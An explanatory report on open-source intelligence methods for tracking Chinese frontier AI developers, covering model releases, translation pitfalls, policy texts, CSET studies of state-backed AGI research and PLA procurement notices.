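# Open-source intelligence methods for tracking Chinese frontier AI developers

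## What is tracked, who tracks it and from which public sources

Open-source intelligence is analysis that uses only material anyone may lawfully obtain. "Open source" here refers to public sources of information, not to open software. Analysts outside China use it to follow Chinese frontier developers, the organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Their sources include Chinese-language news and policy documents, procurement notices, patents, a state register of AI services, career records, technical papers and the models themselves.

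Open-source intelligence is much older than the AI industry. *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the American practice to 1941 and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, whose open-source work consisted largely of translating the foreign press. The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) gives the current official definition, "intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. *What is OSINT, Really?*, from pangearesearch, quotes an older definition in US law that mentions only publicly available information. The addition of "commercially" matters in practice because customs records, company registries and archives of job advertisements often require a subscription. Anyone may buy access, but readers who can't afford it cannot check the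 result.

Secret collection (intercepted messages, recruited informants, hacked servers) does not count as open-source intelligence. Leaks are harder to classify. Everyone can read a stolen memo once somebody posts it, but the person who posted it may have broken the law, and readers often cannot tell whether the text is complete or genuine. A strict analyst leaves it out. Press stories that rest on unnamed insiders fall in between, because readers can see the article but cannot check the evidence behind it. When DeepSeek sought new money in October 2026, some reports put the round at $12 billion or more and others at up to $15 billion, and outsiders had no way to choose between them (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

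Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, points out that people use the term "open-source intelligence" both for a discipline inside the intelligence services and for the work of a wide mix of researchers, journalists and firms who operate in public. Nearly all the publicly available work on Chinese AI developers comes from the second group. Its main advantage is that other people can check the sources and find mistakes. But the developers can also read it and learn which of their records attract attention.

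### The developers

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download, run and modify the weights (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*), but usually keeps the training data private. An analyst who has the weights can count the parameters and test the model without the developer's knowledge. With a closed model, the analyst can only send queries to the company's own service, which the company may change at any time.

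DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also funded it. It regularly publishes the weights of its main models. In September 2026 it reportedly hired underwriters for a Shanghai listing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). A listing would require DeepSeek, a secretive company, to publish its accounts.

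Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3 together with a technical report, according to *China Focus* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Moonshot began selling access to its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model went on sale through Moonshot's online interface on 23 October, with the weights promised by 4 November. By 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted it as open-weight.

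Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has the broadest range of models, which it releases under the name Qwen. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" line to be opened, according to a Korean forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights closed. Smaller Qwen4 models are to have open weights.

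Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, and its funders include big technology companies and state entities. It has published weights for earlier models in its GLM series. According to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), GLM-5.4 became available to subscribers to Zhipu's coding service on 23 November 2026, when the company planned to release the weights but had not yet done so.

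MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes text and video models and published the weights of its M1 and M2 text models in 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has released smaller models openly but kept its strongest Doubao models closed. Its Doubao chatbot had 419 million users in September 2026, according to a market researcher cited in Caijing's weekly roundup, *科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）* (高, 2026). The same roundup reported that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and said the weights would follow soon. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment service Alipay, publishes models under the name Ling. Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026) listed a medical Ling model published on 23 November.

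"Open" describes a particular release on a particular date better than it describes a company. For example, an analyst who classifies Alibaba as open based on what it did in August will be wrong about what it did in November.

These eight names are also only a watchlist. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release strong models openly, and newcomers can come from unexpected places. The food-delivery company Meituan, which Gul (2026) presents as the most curious case in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, already had a LongCat model near the top of the open-weight field in the public leaderboard ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues printed in December 2025. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, with LongCat 2.0, at least half a year after the leaderboard first listed the company.

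### Five questions

Analysts track how capable the models are, who builds them, how much computing power the developers have, what ties they have to the state and the army, and how fast their internal research is progressing.

Capability is the easiest of these to track, since anyone can test a released model. Analysts usually summarize it as the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one on the same tests. Raschka, who compares open-weight with proprietary models, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Such estimates can vary a lot with the choice of test. Stan reported that in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, 75.7 to 74.2, but lost on another, 48.5 to 59.6. Developers also choose which scores to publish. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the US government's testing body, the Center for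 AI Standards and Innovation, found that many leading models perform differently under independent testing.

Computing power is harder to establish. Analysts often want to know a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, but developers seldom publish an inventory of their chips, and US export controls give Chinese developers a reason not to. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make them. It has revised the rules several times since, and by November 2026 it had extended them to remotely accessed computing power in third countries, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost's *Edge AI Daily 早报（11月19日）*. A developer may therefore be using chips that it bought before a rule took effect, weaker chips that the rules allowed, Chinese chips, rented chips abroad or smuggled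 ones, and each leaves different evidence.

The Nvidia chips that come up most often belong to two generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper, from 2022, includes the H100 and H200, as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made less powerful to comply with the export rules for China at the time. Blackwell, announced in 2024, is faster, and the US government restricts its export to China more tightly. Knowing the generation helps analysts estimate how much computing a given number of chips can do and judge whether the developer could have bought them legally.

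Research on who builds the models covers where staff studied, where they worked before and whether they stay. This information helps assess how far China depends on people who trained abroad and what happens to a small company when a few employees leave.

Ties to the state and the army are easy to misread because a "tie" can mean a state fund among the shareholders, a public contract, a meeting with the premier, or an army laboratory that has downloaded a free model. By one count that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, at least 72 local government agencies were using DeepSeek models by March 2025. DeepSeek reportedly helped with some such installations, but an agency can also download open weights without telling the company, and the count does not distinguish between these cases. The same caution applies to ties with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

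The pace of internal research is the least visible, because a company may work on a model for months before anyone outside sees it. Companies sometimes disclose this work themselves. Alongside GLM-5.4, Zhipu announced that a much larger model was coming, and Yicai reported that it would have three trillion parameters and might appear the next month. Otherwise outsiders have to infer the pace from papers, job advertisements and the intervals between releases, but a short interval may only mean that the company stopped holding back finished models.

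### Indicators and base rates

Analysts can directly measure a model's performance on a test by running it, and its size by counting the parameters in its weights file. Most other evidence in this field consists of indicators, which are observable facts, such as a patent count, that analysts take as signs of something outsiders cannot observe. An indicator's value depends on its base rate, meaning how common it is among all organisations, including those that never become important.

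In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 Chinese AI companies will train a frontier model within two years. Eight of those 10 advertise for engineers who can run training on thousands of chips, but so do 99 of the other 990, out of ambition or to impress investors. The indicator then has a base rate of about 11% (107 companies), and the chance that a company showing it will train a frontier model is 8 in 107, or about 7%. This is better than the 1% chance for a company picked at random, but an analyst who raised the alarm at every such advertisement would be wrong more than nine times in ten. If only 10 of the other companies had advertised, the chance would be 8 in 18, or 44%.

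Only the number of unimportant companies that advertised changed between the two versions. A study that starts from a famous developer and looks back through its records does not collect that number.

### The groups that do the tracking

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in early 2019, translates Chinese documents and analyses data on research, patents and jobs. Recent translations on its *Reports* page include a national standard for the safety of generative AI services and a list of 67 technologies that the Chinese government most wants to commercialise. Open Philanthropy, a funder with a long-standing concern about risks from advanced AI, recommended $55 million to launch CSET, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET announced that a later agreement with its main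 funder took the total above $100 million.

CSET's *Open Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis* argues that US agencies have neglected open sources for decades, while China employs more than 60,000 people to collect and analyse foreign science and technology. It recommends a new national centre for such work. CSET does this work itself and has a stake in how it is regarded, so one would expect it to take roughly this view. But its criticism of the agencies has outside support, since CSIS also judged that they had yet to decide where to place open-source work.

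Epoch AI is a research non-profit that estimates training compute and compares models across many tests. Philanthropic grants fund much of its work, but AI companies have commissioned some of it, including FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid Epoch to build. This funding is relevant when using Epoch's comparisons of American and Chinese models, though it isn't evidence that they are inaccurate. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, has traced the education and careers of DeepSeek's researchers.

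The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), in Canberra, ranks countries by their highly cited research and keeps a database on Chinese universities' links to the military. Australia's defence department is a major funder of ASPI, and foreign governments and arms manufacturers have also contributed. Chinese officials bring up this funding when they dispute ASPI's findings. C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington, uses company registries and trade records to track smuggling and procurement networks.

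Trivium sells analysis of Chinese policy to companies and investors, who mostly pay to learn what a regulator will do next. These clients see more of the analysis than the public does. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, translates interviews with Chinese founders and engineers and publishes commentary on them. Individuals also contribute a good deal, including engineers who test a new model on the day it appears.

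### What each source can answer, and when

The delays below are rough working values. They run from the event to the moment when an outsider can read about it.

| Source | Questions it can help answer | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights, or access to a closed model | Capability; with weights, also model size as a clue to computing power | None at release, but months after training |
| Technical papers | Capability, computing power, people | Days to weeks after release |
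| Chinese-language news, interviews and policy texts | All five, unevenly | Same day in Chinese, weeks or months in translation |
| Tenders (requests for bids) and award notices (which name the winner) | State and army ties, computing power | Days to weeks after the decision |
| Trade records | Computing power | One month to several |
| State register of AI services | Which services the regulator has admitted | Weeks to months |
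| Patents | People, direction of research | Up to 18 months after filing |
| Company filings | Computing costs, owners, state ties | Months; little before a listing |
| Author lists and career records | People | Days for papers, months for job changes |
| Job advertisements | Pace and direction of research, computing power | Almost none, but advertisements vanish |

Technical papers appear quickly compared with the other sources in this table. For four flagship model families of 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues report that DeepSeek published its report on R1 two days after launch, Zhipu took a week and a half for GLM-4.5, Alibaba two weeks for Qwen3 and Moonshot two and a half weeks for Kimi K2. An analyst who has to judge a model on launch day has only the company's announcement and whatever tests they can run in an afternoon. Patent filings become public only after 18 months. A model can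 lose its lead within a few months, so by then a filing describes work from several models ago and is more useful for reconstructing a developer's history than for judging its present position.

Language also adds a delay. An AI agent drafts Peng's weekly digest, and he then checks it. In one week of September 2026, he tracked 297 stories on Chinese AI, including 204 in Chinese and 89 in English.

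## Translating and reading Chinese-language texts

Analysts cannot translate everything that Chinese ministries, institutes, companies and reporters publish about AI, so they must first decide what to collect. Considering each text's intended audience helps. Ministries write for the officials below them, institutes for their funders and future staff, and companies for their customers and investors. The trade press often repeats what companies tell it.

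CSIS publishes the selection criteria for Interpret: China, a translation project it started in 2022. Its staff consider who wrote and published a text, how widely others cite it, whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might influence policy, and whether the author means to send a signal to readers at home or abroad. These criteria work well for finding influential texts but poorly for finding a small company that nobody cites yet.

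CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research*, from July 2023, sets out a more mechanical procedure for journal articles. The team searched the open internet and journal databases in Chinese and English, including CNKI, which has since closed parts of its holdings to foreign users. An expert removed irrelevant papers, and the team scored the rest. A paper got two points if the expert thought it significant, and one each for a highly ranked journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. If it had three or more points, the team searched for other work by its authors. That step added about 130 papers, and further searches brought the collection to 850, mostly from 2018 to 2022.

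### From Chinese into English

CSET has its own translation team, which concentrates on laws, standards and government plans. Its translations from late 2025 and early 2026 include the Communist Party's priorities for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) and industrial policies on AI in manufacturing and on brain-computer interfaces. In 2026 it added the amended Cybersecurity Law and the export control rules for dual-use goods. By July it had also published translations of a plan for AI in education, a draft regulation on ethics reviews and a draft policy on training data. CSET groups related translations in short posts called Translation Snapshots, and it translates on request, free of charge, for the US government, universities and non-profits. All the texts named here come from the Party or the state, so they reveal much more about government policy than about developers such as DeepSeek.

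CSET maintains a glossary of more than 15,000 terms to keep its translations consistent. Its data platform, ETO, made the glossary public in December 2024. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, is the sole author and has the final say. He marks doubtful entries as tentative, asks readers to report mistakes, and warns that he is not an expert in most of the technical fields. Having one person decide makes it easier to follow a term across documents, but it can also spread his mistakes from one document to the next.

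Official English versions are no substitute for working from the Chinese text. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) found that the Chinese foreign ministry's translations vary in quality and sometimes differ from the Chinese, partly because the two versions are written for different readers.

Conventional machine translation is fast and handles single sentences well, but it has more trouble with long documents, where the meaning of one sentence may depend on another several paragraphs earlier. Chinese verbs have no tenses, so writers rely on context and on small words such as 将 ("will") and 已 ("already"). If a translation drops one of these, a planned computing centre can appear to be already built. A large language model can process the whole document together with a glossary, which prevents many such errors, but its fluent prose makes the remaining ones harder to notice. A sensible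 routine is for a model to translate everything and a reader of Chinese to check the names, dates, amounts and any sentence on which the conclusion depends.

Some terms are difficult even for a good translator. Translators render 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general AI" or "general-purpose AI". To most English readers, AGI means a machine that matches humans at most mental tasks. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, concluded from hundreds of Chinese documents that the term covers any more broadly capable AI, whether below or above the human level. They recommended "general AI", though by 2025 Hannas and Chang were using "AGI" in their titles. Beijing's city government used the Chinese term in May 2023 for a category that included large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A city plan to promote 通用人工智能 may therefore be much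 less ambitious than "Beijing plans AGI" would suggest.

### Names

Names need the most care in translation because they show who is doing the work. MITRE (2014), an American research organisation, noted that names are often the most important information in a translated text, and that a badly translated name can spoil the translation of the words around it. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, which covers 343 contract notices from the PLA and state defence companies, warns that its machine-translated columns are especially poor on the names of companies, universities, military organisations and products. GDELT Project's *Experiments with Machine Translation* gives examples of software turning Google into "Gooplike" and Dell into "Deal", and reports particular trouble with the names of Chinese companies, including some of the largest.

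Many Chinese company names consist of ordinary words. Moonshot AI's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "the dark side of the Moon", and DeepSeek's, 深度求索, means roughly "seeking in depth". If a program translates these names literally, readers may not realize that the text mentions a company, and a search for the company's English name won't find it.

Institutes are easy to confuse because their names are so similar. The Chinese names of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (北京智源人工智能研究院) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院) differ by two characters. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two institutes in the same development zone: 武汉人工智能研究院, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads, and 北京大学武汉人工智能研究院, which belongs to Peking University. The second name contains the first, so a search for the first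 institute also returns every mention of the second.

Military names are also hard to interpret. CSET explains that state defence companies count as extensions of the PLA in Chinese procurement records, so the "purchasing unit" in a notice may be an aerospace manufacturer. The PLA also replaces parts of some notices with Xs, and units may appear under a code number. Reorganisations make old names misleading. For example, the Strategic Support Force existed when the PLA issued these notices in 2020 but was dissolved in April 2024.

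The best precaution is to keep the Chinese characters next to every English name. Murphy normally uses an organisation's official English name, but he makes a few exceptions for names he finds misleading. For example, he writes "Central Propaganda Department" instead of the official "Central Publicity Department". Many Chinese organisations have no official English name, and ETO treats any translation of their names as provisional.

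### How much authority a text carries

A translated plan can look equally official whether it comes from the Party leadership or a city district. Most of the examples below come from a policy timeline in *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which covers AI that acts through a body, such as a robot.

| Kind of text | What a reader can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Party Central Committee document | National direction, with few details | October 2025: embodied AI among technologies for faster development |
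| Government work report | The cabinet's priorities for the year | March 2025: first mention of embodied AI |
| Funding guideline | Which research applicants can get money for | January 2025: the National Natural Science Foundation's call on interactive agents |
| City or district plan | Local targets, sometimes with sums | February 2025: Beijing aims to deploy some 10,000 robots |
| Draft rule | What a regulator is considering | Draft regulation on ethics reviews for AI |
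| Delegate's proposal | What one delegate wants | A call to make AGI a national project |
| Institute brochure or company statement | How the organisation wants others to see it | A claim to be building AGI |

Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), called for a national project and compared AGI in importance to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. CSET accurately reports that he made the comparison to high-level state bodies, but this is easy to misread as evidence that the government had agreed. According to *AI proposals at Two Sessions*, Zhu was arguing that China *should* give AGI this status, as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body.

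Experienced readers can also disagree about the same document. CSET's July 2023 study traced China's intention to create AGI to the State Council's 2017 AI plan. A month earlier, Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* found that the plan and its successors rarely mention general systems. It dated the change to April 2023, when a summary of a senior leaders' meeting discussed the subject. Heide's reading seems safer, since a long plan can mention a technology without making it a priority. The dispute mattered less by October 2025 if the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* is right that AGI had become a top-priority project for the Party's technology planners.

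### The studies of state-backed general AI

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and Huey-Meei Chang have produced the longest series of studies of this kind, most of them at CSET. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), they argued that China was seeking a "first-mover advantage" in AI by modelling human cognition. In 2022, they and two colleagues listed about 30 organisations to watch, choosing them by standing, accomplishments, published research and "declarations of intent" in Chinese sources.

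The ten organizations that Hannas and colleagues placed on the conventional computing route included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, BIGAI and Bohai University, where a lecturer in the education faculty ran annual AGI conferences. Zhipu, founded in 2019, was missing, although the entry for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence named Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, among its leaders. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet.

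In May 2023 Chang and Hannas published a report on BIGAI alone, based on newly available public material about its goals, organisation, methods and staff. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes a state-backed institute, created in late 2020, with AGI as its only mission. It had recruited some 30 top scientists with degrees from leading American and British universities. It also had premises for a staff of 1,000, though these mainly show how large it hoped to become. Zhu, who had run a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years, rejected large language models as misguided and economically infeasible. He favoured "small data, big task", in which a system learns to do many things from little data and acquires common sense about the physical world.

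The team used the 850 papers to test whether Chinese scientists' research matched their public statements. It found work on every topic it considered a step towards general AI, and CSET concluded that the Chinese effort was genuine. That conclusion seems right, but the rankings of organisations are weaker evidence. Of the 20 organisations that the 2022 study had highlighted for their stated interest in AGI, 17 appeared in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The team took this as support for its earlier choices. But it had also searched for scientists it already knew and looked through institutes' own websites, which made familiar organisations likely to rank well.

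The study also credits five Beijing institutions with 587 of the papers, or 70%. That total adds five separate counts, so a paper with authors at both BIGAI and Peking University is counted twice. The two institutions share staff, including Zhu, so the true percentage is almost certainly lower. Large language models, which would soon matter most, were "not a specific focus of this study".

In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubted that such models alone could lead to general AI. They also searched for papers on both subjects, found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and chose 24 of the rest as examples of research on the models' shortcomings. One of the 24, a 2021 paper by Zou Xu, Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie, presents a method for steering the output of language models. Tang had already founded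 Zhipu, and Yang later founded Moonshot. Researchers who study the flaws of these models may be looking for an alternative or preparing to build better language models.

That report came out in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. In May, Hannas, Chang and Chou wrote that DeepSeek's success showed that the US and its allies "lack a reliable system" to track Chinese AI. This is partly right, but a bigger system with the same search terms would mostly have collected more texts of the same kind. A CSET researcher quoted in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) said the DeepSeek surprise "opened Western eyes but also closed them", because people now overlooked the other Chinese routes to AGI.

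Later events support part of the work. The state did back embodied AI, which Zhu and others had promoted. The 2022 study also predicted copies of BIGAI, first in Shanghai and then in the provinces, and that November Peking University opened its Wuhan institute with Zhu as chief scientist. But the leading Chinese AI developers in 2026 are companies that got there with the large models Zhu had rejected, and his institutes have yet to show a comparable result. At a forum in October 2024 he presented version 1.0 of a "large-scale social simulator" for Wuhan, and a BIGAI colleague later described a virtual society of millions of people. Hannas and colleagues take these descriptions from the developers and their backers. It is still unclear whether embodied AI will eventually get further than language models.

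### Reading aims as achievements, and watching the wrong organisations

Analysts can easily mistake a statement of aims for a report of results. In 2021 Alibaba announced a model with 10 trillion parameters, and the head of the laboratory responsible spoke of reaching "a level close to human beings". To judge what the model could do, an analyst needs evidence outsiders can check, such as weights, independent test scores or a working service, because a parameter count does not measure ability.

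Indicators of intent also need to be compared with a base rate. Hannas and colleagues present their monitoring of Xiamen University as a success. They found an AI institute with research on machine vision and cognitive science, partnerships with the four largest Chinese technology companies, professors who mentioned AGI, and a well-known AGI advocate as visiting professor. They admitted finding no "hot" AGI programme but concluded that the university was moving back towards one. They did not check how many other Chinese universities would have shown similar indicators.

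Better translation does not prevent the more serious mistake of watching the wrong organisations. A state institute talks about its aims because it has to justify its budget, attract recruits and keep its political sponsors interested, while a private company with its own money can keep quiet. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and its founder explained his plans in only a few Chinese-language interviews. An analyst who ranks organisations by how much they publish about AGI will therefore place BIGAI, a state institute, far above DeepSeek.

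In the 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues described how they had failed to notice Wuhan's growing role in AI. They had seen a grant of $10.2 million to a scientist there, but treated it as an outlier because the average for such projects was about $118,000. They blamed the lack of a robust monitoring protocol and proposed a "watchboard" for Chinese AI, which would regularly search databases and the internet for 100 to 200 keywords, including the names of selected scientists. Three years later they published a report on the state projects in Wuhan, while DeepSeek was based in Hangzhou.

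One alternative is to start from finished models. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, examined 26 models built by Chinese developers. This avoids mistaking developers' plans for achievements, but it misses organisations that have not yet released a model, such as DeepSeek when the study appeared in April 2023.

Defenders of reading official texts for their aims reply that those aims determine where money and people go years later. Their best example is embodied AI. Beijing's city government called for research on it in May 2023, and a robot innovation centre opened in the city that November. The subject entered the national government work report in March 2025, so anyone who had read the city's document when it came out had almost two years' warning of the national policy. By then, according to Hannas and colleagues, about ten provinces and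 cities had written embodied AI or robots into their own reports. MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, lists embodied AI as a priority in the new five-year plan.

The reply is partly convincing, but embodied AI was chosen as an example with hindsight. The same passage of the 2023 document also named "general agents" and "brain-like intelligence". A fair test would count how many such items from city plans reach national policy and how many do not. The method should also work better for robotics, which depends on public money, industrial parks and local deployment targets, than for a company like DeepSeek that could pay for its own research.

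## Procurement tenders, contract awards and trade records

Procurement notices are closer to actual spending than city plans, which can go unfunded for years. In a notice, a particular buyer describes what it wants and often how much it will pay. Analysts of Chinese AI use these notices mainly to study ties to the state and the military, and to learn which chips Chinese institutions have or want.

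Civilian public bodies post their procurement notices on the China Government Procurement Network, a Ministry of Finance website. The PLA has its own platform, and universities often publish purchases on their own sites. One purchase can produce several notices at different stages, and they support different conclusions.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of procurement intent (采购意向公开) | A buyer is planning a purchase | Whether the purchase will go ahead |
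| Request for quotations (询价) or open tender (公开招标) | What the buyer wants, often with a budget and deadline | Whether anyone can supply it |
| Sole-source announcement (单一来源采购公告) | Which supplier the buyer chose without competition | Whether the two went on to sign and fulfil a contract |
| Winning bid announcement (中标公示) | The winner and usually the price | Whether the goods arrived and matched the description |
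| Acceptance report, photograph of the installed machine, or paper reporting its use | Delivery | How much the buyer uses it, and how well it works |

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) treats requests as signs of demand, meaning equipment the PLA sought, and contract awards as signs of supply, meaning equipment it "ostensibly received". The word "ostensibly" is needed because buyers announce the winner before the goods arrive. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). An award is therefore better evidence than a tender, but it doesn't prove delivery. Buyers may also change or cancel a purchase, as they did in 2,845 of the 66,207 notices from 2020 that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected.

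The publishers had marked about a quarter of those notices confidential or secret, and outsiders could see little more than their titles. Statements of requirements, which gave the earliest indication of future purchases, were restricted most often, at 52%, compared with 30% of requests for bids and 12% of awards.

### From notices to a dataset

No analyst can read tens of thousands of notices closely. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the six-step procedure CSET used to reduce a large collection of PLA documents to the tenders related to AI. The classification method comes from an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), whose appendix gives more detail.

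1. Gather the notices. For the 2026 study these were almost all procurement announcements, disclosures of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders.
2. Filter them with a long list of Chinese keywords, from 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") to 虹膜识别 ("iris recognition").
3. Classify the remaining notices twice, once by applying further keyword lists to the project titles and once with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model that works from a standard prompt and definition. If the two results agree, accept them. If they differ, a person reads the notice and decides.
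4. Have the language model translate the title and text into English and extract the main details.
5. Review a large part of the results by hand and pick out the tenders relevant to the study.
6. Check the translations of those tenders against the original Chinese.

The definition in the third step is broad, covering anything that "may involve" the development or use of AI, including hardware and data processing, and excluding only medical systems. The title keywords include the Chinese for "data", "server" and "experiment". Some terms are also ambiguous. 自主 means "autonomous", as in an autonomous drone, but it also occurs in 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), a stock phrase for domestic technology.

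When the keywords and the model agree, nobody reads the notice, so a mistake they share can go undetected. CSET checked a subset of the translations and extracted data by hand, but the appendices give neither the size of the subset nor an error rate. Anyone who repeats the procedure should have a person read a random sample of accepted and rejected notices.

The first keyword filter matters most, because anything it removes never reaches the model. The 2025 keyword list includes Huawei's PanGu model and the Chinese for "graphics processor", but not DeepSeek, Qwen or any Nvidia model numbers. The entry for "large model" would catch most requests for DeepSeek, but the filter might remove a short notice for "8 × H100".

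### What CSET found

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 public contract awards for equipment, drawn from notices that PLA units and state defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They used fourteen keywords, such as 智能 ("intelligent") and 无人 ("unmanned"), and found 523 matches. They then removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as contracts for military education that contained the word "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public awards.

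The authors sorted the 343 contracts by use and put 121 under autonomous vehicles and 63 under intelligence and surveillance. To check their sorting, they had Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, label the contracts too. Its labels matched theirs in half the cases. One author then reviewed the mismatches and changed some of the labels, and in a second run the match rate rose to 62%. Part of that rise may have come only from the author moving towards Elicit's answers.

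The study also estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but the 205 contracts with available prices totaled only about $49 million over eight months, an average of $240,000 each. The larger figure matches 1.9% of the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion. That would be a fair estimate only if AI contracts cost about as much as other equipment contracts, and it is too high if they cost less. The study described the figure as a floor because its data omitted classified projects and much research funding. Outsiders can't tell whether these omissions outweigh any overestimate from contract size.

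McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices for 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 different winners. They looked more closely at organisations that had won at least two contracts. Assigning subsidiaries to the parent companies named on their websites reduced the number of these organisations from 439 to 338. The 2,090 notices with a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is close to the 2020 average.

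Almost three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership, but state-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places. CSET relied on the companies' descriptions of themselves and expects many of the apparently private ones to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The finding supports the view that the PLA buys from a wide range of suppliers, but it doesn't reliably measure how many of them are independent.

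McFaul and colleagues also found growth in the number of notices, from 1,039 in May through December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They left out the earlier months because records were missing for early 2023. They reported the increase as 16%, but it is 20%. The counts alone don't show whether the PLA bought more AI or just published more of its purchases.

Comparing the two studies would be even riskier. The monthly number of AI awards was almost three times as high in 2023 and 2024 as in 2020, but CSET changed both its keywords and its definition between the studies.

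The 2026 study applied the same definition to requests from 2023 and 2024 and found more than 9,000 AI-related tenders. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another listed over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. A third was for a language model that could detect early signs of a disease outbreak. Most tenders had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA was mostly experimenting and building prototypes. They had no evidence about how many requests led to a working system.

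Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 tenders does not give a success rate, because the same project can appear first as a disclosure of intent and then as a tender, and the PLA may award a contract without publishing the result.

Probasco and colleagues did not count tenders by military task or AI technique because they thought such counts could mislead. Some tenders contained too little detail to classify, and others covered several tasks. The trouble with Elicit in 2021 supports their decision. But without counts, readers have to trust the team's judgement when it reports an emphasis on, for example, detecting American ships and submarines.

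Readers cannot check the individual tenders either. The study quotes many of them but cites none, because the documents were no longer online and the authors considered them sensitive. They invite readers to ask about sources. By contrast, CSET released data on all 343 contracts in 2021.

Probasco and colleagues mention requests for DeepSeek models but don't cite the notices. The documents in their study end in December 2024, a month before R1 made the company famous. If the dates are right, at least one PLA buyer had noticed DeepSeek before most foreign analysts did. Without a document number or an archived copy, outsiders can't rule out that the remark drew on later material. Saving a copy of each notice on the day of collection would avoid this problem.

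### Models and chips named in the notices

Buyers often specify an AI model or a chip by name. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. It also found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not determine whether the institutions had obtained the Nvidia chips before the export controls, or whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives.

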